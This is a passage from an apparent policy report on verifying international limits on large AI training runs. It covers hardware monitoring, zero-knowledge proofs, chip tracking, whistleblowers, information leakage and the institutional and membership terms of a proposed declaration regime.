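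A large training run also needs a larger monitored area than a chatbot service. A self-contained group of a few hundred chips can answer customers' questions, with a tap on the link that carries the text. In the honest run, all 16,384 chips constantly exchange data, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster or read its much faster internal links. Engineers are still testing whether the second option is affordable.

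The sealed room is the most dangerous part for the developer, because computers that the verifier controls work there on the actual model. A rogue computer could leak one bit of information, a single yes or no, with each deliberately wrong answer. The two sides would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate and where to put the room. Putting one in every data centre keeps secrets on site but means guarding more rooms. Harack and colleagues describe a single data centre that both sides oversee, which is easier to guard but requires the developer to send its secrets there. Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

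Power meters could provide a cheaper cross-check, since thousands of busy chips draw a lot of electricity. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the operator controls how efficiently the chips work. A meter also cannot confirm that the declared work used the power. Meters are more useful for testing whether a developer's reported hours are plausible than for showing what the chips ran.

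### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a sealed room. The developer keeps its data and sends the verifier a mathematical proof, for example that a specific calculation on the hashed data gives a certain result. The verifier can check the proof without learning the data.

The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce a zero-knowledge proof. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one older Nvidia chip to prove that a model with 13 billion adjustable numbers had correctly processed 2,048 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). At that rate, 3,000 sampled checks would take one chip 28 days, or 100 chips less than seven hours. That is practical, but it covers only the use of a small finished model, not training. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a whole training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as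 the training itself. For a 67-day run, the proof would take more than 90,000 years on the chips used for training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way around this. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, starting model and design. At every training step, it also publishes hashes of some intermediate results. When the verifier challenges a step, the developer repeats it on ordinary chips. The proof then only has to show that the results match the hashes and that randomly chosen pieces of the arithmetic are correct. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, and expect a working demonstration to take about three years, until around mid-2029.

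Nobody has measured those costs on a complete system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems. The design fits the honest run because Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. It does not yet cover models that use only some of their parameters at a time, training that rewards good answers, or runs spread over several data centres. Developers of the most capable models increasingly rely on the first two.

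Even a perfect proof reveals the statement it proves. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that if a public description fits only one possible system, anyone can work out the system from it, however good the cryptography is. A developer gives away little by proving that its run was "above 10²⁵ operations", but a great deal by proving the exact total and design. The negotiators who word the claim therefore affect leakage as much as the engineers do. The service around the proof also leaks information. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that a commercial AI service used the promised model, lists what it does not hide, including usage counts, response times and a public log of outages.

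Some checks cannot be zero-knowledge. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method works for all calculations that depend on an outside answer, such as an expert's judgement or a laboratory test, even if the verifier has plenty of time. In the paper's example, a company wants to prove that a secret molecule passes a test, but a partner who asks a laboratory to test the molecule must give its structure, and so has to know the secret.

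Counting operations needs no outside answer, so this result does not affect the rule in the example. It could affect a rule that forbids models able to help someone make a weapon, if experts have to judge the model's answers. Chiesa and colleagues show that the problem is solved if whoever gives the outside answer signs it digitally, because the developer can then prove that it holds a genuine signed answer. But the expert still sees the secret and has to keep it.

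### What staff can report

Interviews and whistleblower schemes need no new technology. A verifier could ask engineers who worked on the honest run what they trained and when, and compare their answers with the declaration. The two main surveys disagree about how well this would work. Scher and Thiergart consider it likely to be effective for many kinds of claim, while Baker and colleagues say its effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

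The more people who know about a secret run, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 50 people know and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 92 per cent. With ten people it is 40 per cent. But the chances are not independent in a country that punishes informers' families, where fear may silence all 50. The verifier therefore learns more about open societies than closed ones from this method, which a government in an open society may consider unfair.

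People are also the hardest source to filter. An engineer who answers a question about the size of a run may mention how the team fixed a problem with it, and the interviewer cannot forget what they heard. Harack points out that both sides can check that a computer program keeps only what it needs, but nobody can check a human inspector this way. Baker and colleagues favour schemes with a narrow scope and no publicity. An interview with fixed questions and the developer's lawyer in the room would reveal fewer secrets, but it would also discourage an employee who wanted to report something.

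### Data centres that nobody declared

An honest developer can open its own site, but it cannot prove that no other site exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that outsiders can detect a hidden facility with the power of about 10,000 H100s. That figure comes from a single analysis, which does not establish how small a facility must be to escape notice. Researchers have done little work on deliberate concealment. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, which makes small sites more useful.

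Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips. A few companies make them, so a regime could record each chip when it leaves the factory and then ask its owner to account for it. Chips sold before the regime began would be harder to trace. National intelligence agencies would look for missing chips, as they did for missile silos, and no confidentiality agreement would limit what they learned while searching.

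No single method can tell a verifier everything it needs to know, so Baker and colleagues recommend combining six: chip features, network taps, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They designed each to work largely independently, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Until more research is complete, they expect that determined states could get around the chip features and external devices. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds search warrants and reviews of training code, although these would expose much more than a hash does.

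Adding layers also exposes more information. A developer that accepts all six layers gives the verifier chip counts, traffic patterns, power readings and staff interviews, which a skilled analyst can combine.

### Measuring what leaks

Daley proposes that cooperative monitoring meet a standard called *filterability*. The mechanism itself should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, so a promise that inspectors will ignore what they weren't supposed to see is not enough. The inspected party should also be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on.

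In theory, Cankaya's network monitor comes close to meeting this standard, because the developer receives a copy of everything that leaves. An interview clearly does not meet it. A managed visit partly meets it, because the host can cover equipment but cannot check what a visitor remembers.

Parts of the standard already work in ordinary software. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that makes an AI service declare each disclosure of a user's data so that the user can inspect it. In a test with AI agents, the declarations slowed tasks by only 0.44 per cent. Daley also cites a recent study of minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. In Daley's view, the study shows that engineers can measure leakage, but not that a whole regime could withstand a hostile state.

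One way to limit what a developer reveals is to count bits. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for checking whether banks lend fairly, notes that each pass-or-fail answer reveals at most one bit. A developer that answered five yes-or-no questions every week would reveal at most 260 bits a year. The model from the honest run takes up about 6.5 trillion bits, so nobody could steal it through those answers.

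A verifier learns more from each answer if it can choose the questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes that an AI auditor read private files inside secure hardware and answer each question with one of four responses: true, false, unsure or error. Each response reveals at most two bits, but 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from a million. An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance or limit how many the verifier can ask.

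The number of bits disclosed is also a poor measure of the harm they do. A single bit can confirm that a military laboratory has started a large run. Daley's main objection to optimistic accounts of verification is that AI can combine such fragments. A series of harmless-looking reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The same reports may show when its next model will be ready if they are combined with satellite pictures, electricity use, job advertisements and published papers. The inspected side also has to consider what better AI systems could later infer from reports a rival has stored.

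Developers could reveal less by reporting sizes in broad bands and answering on a fixed schedule whether or not anything had happened, so that the timing of a reply revealed nothing. The verifier could also delete old reports, although the developer could never be sure that it had. But the rule in the example requires developers to declare large runs in advance. The agreement exists to provide the date and rough size of those runs, so no cryptography can hide them from the verifier.

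The objection is therefore strong for schedules, military links and a country's total capacity, but weak for models and training methods, which good engineering might protect. Companies have more to gain from these verification methods than defence ministries do. In the numerical example of two rival states, a deal was impossible once leakage passed a certain level. Nobody has measured how much a real data centre would leak.

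Daley also expects the problem to reinforce itself. A state that fears espionage restricts what it reveals, which leaves doubt about its compliance, and sceptics in the other country use that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis can reduce the doubt, but it also increases the state's fear of espionage.

*When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that once a check reveals only whether a claim is true, an honest party has no good reason to refuse it. This follows from the earlier argument about silence and guilt if the check imposes no burden and the party believes it leaks nothing. Neither condition holds yet for AI training. A developer that refused Cankaya's sealed room today could reasonably reply that nobody has built one or tested its security.

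Joint tests would make that reply less convincing. Shih and colleagues call for research that both countries can trust, with public authorities and companies taking part. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent for joint testing. It tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions before governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban. That work took two decades. Daley argues that an AI equivalent would need short test cycles, which could begin unofficially with each country running the same trials in parallel.

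## Membership terms that keep actors in

Engineers can reduce what a check reveals, but negotiators decide who carries it out, who reads the results, how quickly the demands grow and what members get in return. An actor that refuses one set of terms may accept another, even if the equipment is the same. Most such concessions also make cheating easier to hide, so negotiators need to work out how much each one weakens verification.

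### Who carries out the inspections

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, April 2026) compares 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements, using a database covering 1959 to 2015 from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. In agreements with only two members, the members inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements (95 per cent). In agreements with more members, the members ran 53 per cent of the arrangements themselves, bodies set up by the treaties ran 26 per cent, and existing outside organisations ran 21 per cent.

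Members find it harder to inspect one another directly as a regime grows. Twenty members form 190 pairs, and few governments could send inspectors to 19 others. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

The choice between a rival's inspectors and international civil servants matters most to a state that fears espionage. A rival's inspectors report what they see to their own government. International civil servants have less reason to do so, but the rival then has to rely on their account of what happened inside the building. A promise not to obstruct other members' satellites and similar equipment is a partial remedy, because it would let a doubtful member check some of the secretariat's work for itself. All ten such clauses in the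 Uppsala database come from two-party agreements, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest including one in an AI treaty with more parties.

Institutions also run 9 of the 13 arrangements that provide for challenging a suspected violator, although they run only 21 per cent of all the arrangements. But according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when a great power protects the suspect. They propose that unusual readings from monitoring equipment should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The secretariat would then have to deal with false alarms, and a cheat who learned the threshold could stay just below it.

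A host will usually want the right to reject individual inspectors. IAEA members have this right, and in September 2023 Iran used it to exclude several of the agency's most experienced specialists. An AI agreement could limit the number of rejections, which would keep most of the host's protection and make the right harder to abuse.

Staffing may be the greater difficulty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an international inspector's salary at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A secretariat that cannot pay enough might borrow experts from governments or companies, as the UN inspectors in Iraq did, but the host would worry about their loyalties. With more automatic monitoring, the secretariat would need fewer experts. Institutional inspectors already use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors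 sent by the parties themselves.

### Who reads the results, and what happens after a leak

A government with evidence of a treaty violation may keep quiet because publishing the evidence would reveal how it was spying. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders learned what the drones could see and had the evidence removed. The United States at first withheld much of its intelligence from the war crimes tribunal. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material and held more hearings in private, the United States shared information that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders.

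Companies face the same dilemma when the information might clear them. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry. Carnegie and Carson report that the Canadian government withheld many documents that could have helped its defence. An AI developer accused of an undeclared training run might do the same if its best defence were a description of its methods.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that an international organisation can protect the intelligence that states share with it by sorting documents by sensitivity, limiting who may read each category, storing them securely and punishing staff who leak. Its experts examine the evidence and publish only their conclusion. Almost half of international organisations have some such process. Carnegie and Carson studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that when the IAEA became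 better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, agrees that such sharing is critical to verification, although it creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors.

This evidence is encouraging, but much of it concerns states that inform on others. These states choose what to disclose and benefit when a rival is embarrassed, whereas an inspected state has less control over what is revealed and may gain nothing. Confidentiality also lets informants decide whom the organisation investigates. Washington might tell an AI secretariat about a hidden Chinese data centre but not about an ally's, and the other members would have trouble noticing the pattern because they could not see the files.

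Members also have to decide whether to publish violations. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity often weakens a regime, because states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. A secretariat could therefore report first to a small council and give the accused a fixed period to respond. But without a deadline for wider disclosure, powerful members could suppress the finding.

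Penalties for leaks are usually the weakest part of these systems. The chemical weapons inspectorate, for example, accepts no liability for a company's loss. An AI regime could set up a compensation fund. If a company expects a 1% chance each year of a leak that would cost it $2 billion, its expected loss is $20 million a year. A fund that paid half of any loss would reduce that to $10 million. Compensation would help much less if an enemy obtained a government's list of military data centres. Negotiators would do better to keep such a list out of the secretariat's files or to require the secretariat to delete old records.

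### Letting the demands grow

A regime can begin with disclosures that do members little harm and ask for more after they have seen how it treats the information. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals on an economics blog, argues that leading American and Chinese companies probably all know the general technical measures of AI progress already, so publishing them is unlikely to alter the balance between the two countries. These measures would be a safe first declaration but, for the same reason, would provide little assurance.

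The United States and China have barely reached this stage. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen summit that public statements did not explain who would staff the new incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society expects any wider arrangement to take at least one to two years and to start with narrow measures on risks that both governments recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. It also identifies a practical obstacle in both countries, where the officials with authority tend not to be the ones who know how to test advanced models. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Joint technical trials would suit this period because they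 need expert staff but no treaty.

Modest duties can become stricter, as they did for military exercises in Europe. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states agreed to announce exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 and added inspections that a host could not refuse. The change took 11 years and required a new Soviet leader. Reporting on biology, by contrast, has stayed voluntary and unverified since the 1980s.

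Trade agreements offer some statistical evidence for the worry that early terms become permanent. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) estimated how much membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and later of the World Trade Organization, increased trade between members. In both, the effect was largest when there were fewest members and shrank as more countries joined, until it was no longer statistically significant. Bearce and colleagues attribute this to consensus decision-making. As tariffs fell, governments turned to other kinds of protection, and any member could block a rule against these. Before 1995, a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it.

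The GATT's history is a warning about voting rules more than about starting with a weak agreement, since the GATT was not weak at the start. An AI agreement could let a large majority approve the next stage, if that majority includes the states with the most computing power. It could also make the first stage expire after a few years unless members adopt the second. An expiry date prevents a weak arrangement from lasting indefinitely, but governments may also let a useful one lapse, as New START shows. A safer rule would keep members' reporting duties in place and reduce their benefits if they missed the deadline.

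Members also need to agree in advance what evidence would justify deeper access. Otherwise hosts and inspecting states can always disagree about whether the monitoring equipment is proven enough to use. They might require, for example, that a device run for six months at ten sites, miss no more than an agreed share of staged violations, and withstand attacks by each side's engineers for a fixed period.

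### What members gain and outsiders lose

Being warned of other states' training runs is a weak reason to join if outsiders get most of the benefit without joining. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, distinguishes benefits that outsiders share from those that members can deny them, such as lower tariffs. If an AI agreement made a dangerous training run less likely, every country would be safer, whether or not it was a member. Members can keep chips, computing time and market access for themselves.

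Harack and colleagues think a deal to share chips could be verified today, as long as the supplier can tolerate the risk that the recipient misuses them. They are more confident about agreements in which states pool resources for a common purpose, because the joint institution can show everyone how it uses them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, is the most detailed proposal to make access a reward for joining. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². No one could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused could face sanctions. The draft would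 let the two leading states verify each other independently. The paper acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American lead, that verification might leak secrets, and that the political will does not yet exist. A limit this low gives AI developers a much stronger reason to stay out than a duty to declare large runs would, so better terms of access might not be enough to bring them in.

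Outsiders can lose access to knowledge as well as goods. The economist Scott Barrett has pointed out that states have more reason to ratify a treaty if its joint research is open only to members. This restriction could work for research on making AI more efficient, but it would be a poor rule for safety research, because everyone gains when a non-member's systems are less dangerous.

A *minimum-participation clause* addresses the fear of disclosing alone, because the agreement binds nobody until enough others have ratified it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer could take effect only after at least 11 states, with two-thirds of world consumption, had joined. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of consumption, according to Gilligan. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with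 non-members, and a fund later helped poorer members replace the chemicals.

Entry-into-force clauses can backfire if they name particular countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it, so each has a veto, and the treaty has never entered into force. It would be better for an AI agreement to take effect once the states that have ratified it hold a set share of the world's advanced chips. But any threshold above about half might still give the United States a veto, because American companies own so much of the world's computing power.

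### Do deeper agreements have fewer members?

Many political scientists expect strict agreements to attract fewer states. Gilligan illustrates the reasoning with eleven states that must adopt a single policy by vote. Suppose the keenest wants 11 inspections a year, the next ten, and so on down to one. If all eleven join, the middle preference wins and every member accepts six. If only the five keenest join, they settle on nine. Those who favour starting with a small group argue that the committed members should set the rules and admit others when they are ready to accept them. In Gilligan's example, the smaller agreement is stricter but produces 45 inspections a year in total, compared with 66 when all eleven join.

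In Gilligan's model, the trade-off between wide membership and strict terms disappears when members can accept different obligations. A reluctant state can then join on lighter terms without weakening anyone else's. The Montreal and Kyoto agreements both set different obligations for different countries. Inspection terms are harder to vary in this way because Brazil and Egypt resist the Additional Protocol, arguing in part that some states escape checks that others must accept.

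Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the general claim on 211 global environmental treaties, counting how many states had ratified each by 2006.

| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant change |
| Enforcement | No significant change |
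| A way to settle disputes | 29% more |
| Financial or technical help for all members | 79% more |
| Help for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

The result for monitoring seems to contradict the idea that disclosure keeps states away, but Bernauer and colleagues warn that much environmental monitoring may exist only on paper. A report on whale catches also reveals less to an enemy than a visit to a military data centre. Governments may have removed demanding checks before opening a treaty for signature, in which case the ratification figures could not show whether such checks deter states from joining. Wan and colleagues find some support for this in arms control, where agreements with many members have weaker verification than two-party ones, even for equally dangerous weapons.

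The figures on assistance are more useful, though the 648 per cent is too large to take literally. Treaties that offer help to poor countries are probably also the ones whose drafters most wanted worldwide membership. For an AI regime, the findings support paying for members' record-keeping and providing a way to settle disputes. They are much weaker evidence that governments would accept intrusive inspection as readily as filing an annual form.

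### A regime for declaring large training runs

The following design combines these choices. It covers training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and its other figures are illustrative.

| Choice | Term |
|---|---|
| What members declare | Large training runs, in advance and in broad size bands, and the number of advanced chips they hold |
| Who checks | A secretariat with its own staff; a host may reject a limited number of inspectors |
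| Who sees the data | Raw records stay on site; the secretariat deletes declarations after two years; other members learn the size band of each run and whether it passed |
| Penalty for leaks | Dismissal, prosecution in the culprit's own country and payment from a common fund |
| How demands grow | Two years of declarations and joint trials, then chip counts and network monitors, then repeated samples of training once the equipment passes agreed tests |
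| What members gain | Easier licences for chips and rented computing from other members, for as long as they comply |
| When it starts | When members hold 85 per cent of the world's advanced chips |
| What outsiders lose | Large chip purchases and large cloud rentals from members |

The easier licences would be among the hardest terms to negotiate, because Washington tightened its chip restrictions in November 2026. Without these licences, the regime would offer much less to states that do not make their own chips.

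Suppose the country with the best AI models fears espionage. It will declare commercial training runs but does not want foreigners near data centres that serve its armed forces. It would worry less about inspections by secretariat staff than by a rival's officers, and keeping records on site would protect its models. It would probably still ask to keep some sites completely closed to inspectors.

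The size of that exemption determines how much undeclared training a member could do. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, the rate in the earlier example of an honest run, a closed site with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in less than three days. A country with that exemption could pass every inspection and still train whatever it liked. If its closed sites held 2,000 chips in total, the same run would take 145 days. That would still allow an undeclared run about every five months, and members would have to lower the cap as better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a dangerous model.

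Slow links between chips could make larger closed sites acceptable, but inspectors would have to go inside to confirm that the links are slow, and engineers could rewire the site afterwards. The host could also keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend. That protects secrets with no loss of assurance, although moving existing equipment would be expensive. None of these terms would attract a state that refuses to join because it expects to win the race.

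A lagging state with 120,000 advanced chips may fear exposing its weakness by letting its rival know how few it has. This fear is reasonable. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials believe AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

Such a state could declare only that it has fewer than 300,000 chips. Other members could not tell whether it had 120,000 or 290,000, so a state with 120,000 could add almost 180,000 more without warning them. To limit this risk, the state could give the secretariat a hash of its full list of chips. The secretariat would draw 300 serial numbers at random from chip makers' sales records and ask to see those chips. If 1 per cent of the chips in the records were missing, the secretariat would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing.

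Visiting all 300 chosen chips would reveal most of the state's large data centres. The host could bring the chips to a neutral building instead, which would hide where they are normally kept but also what they are normally used for. This method depends on accurate sales records, and it would fail if the state made its own chips and controlled the manufacturer's records. The secretariat would then need access to the factories, which may be more sensitive than the data centres.

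Stronger cryptography could eventually help here. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on Tsinghua University's website, Dong supports using it to check developers' claims, but that is one academic's view and does not commit Beijing. Access to rented computing power would give a lagging state a more immediate reason to join, provided the supplier could not use the rental to study that state's research.

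For a cloud firm that fears losing customers to a provider that doesn't ask them for information, a narrow rule would help most. It would apply only to a customer that rents more than 2,000 chips for 30 days, and the customer's name would go to the firm's own regulator instead of the foreign secretariat. All members would start the rule on the same day, and outside providers would have trouble buying enough chips to take the business.

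The narrow rule leaves a gap because a developer could split a large run across several accounts. Two thousand chips running for 30 days perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, so five accounts just below the limit could get close to a run of 10²⁵. Coordinating the work across providers would slow the run but might not prevent it. Providers could check each other's lists for the same customer. To protect honest customers, they would need a method that uses a secret key, because anyone could identify names from ordinary hashes by hashing a directory of companies and comparing the results. Even that method would miss a developer who rented through five shell companies, which were easy to set up in the financial experiments.

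A lower limit would close more of the gap and drive away more customers. Negotiators could start with the high limit and lower it only if the secretariat found evidence of splitting. Firms would have some warning of the change, but so would developers who wanted to evade the lower limit.

### When to leave a holdout outside

Some people would put less effort into accommodation. Before the Trump–Xi summit, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only narrow talks combined with maximum pressure from export controls could change its calculations. Such pressure works by making it less attractive to stay outside an agreement. It weakens as China builds its own chips, and it gives Beijing another reason to suspect that any inspection would serve American strategy.

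A regime meant to limit the race between the United States and China needs both countries as members. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They thought a pause binding only those two countries would last longer, but that another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

For smaller holdouts, whether to offer lighter terms depends on what they ask for. Suppose full inspection catches 90 per cent of forbidden runs, and cheating is spread evenly across the world's chips. Also suppose a state with a tenth of those chips will join only under terms so light that inspectors would catch 30 per cent of its forbidden runs. The regime would catch 84 per cent of all forbidden runs if the state joined, compared with 81 per cent if it stayed out and its runs went undetected.

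That small gain disappears if the exemption spreads. If existing members with another 5 per cent of the world's chips obtain the same terms, the regime is back at 81 per cent. If members with another 30 per cent obtain them, it falls to 66 per cent. National intelligence would detect some violations by an outsider, which strengthens the case for leaving it out, though less so if the outsider rents computing power to members' companies.

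Negotiators should be more willing to accept terms that protect secrets irrelevant to verification than terms that exempt places from inspection, as the US–Saudi nuclear substitute does. If a state insists on closing sites large enough for a forbidden training run, its membership would provide little assurance. Members could instead refuse to sell it large numbers of chips, monitor it from outside, and let it join later on the terms everyone else accepted.
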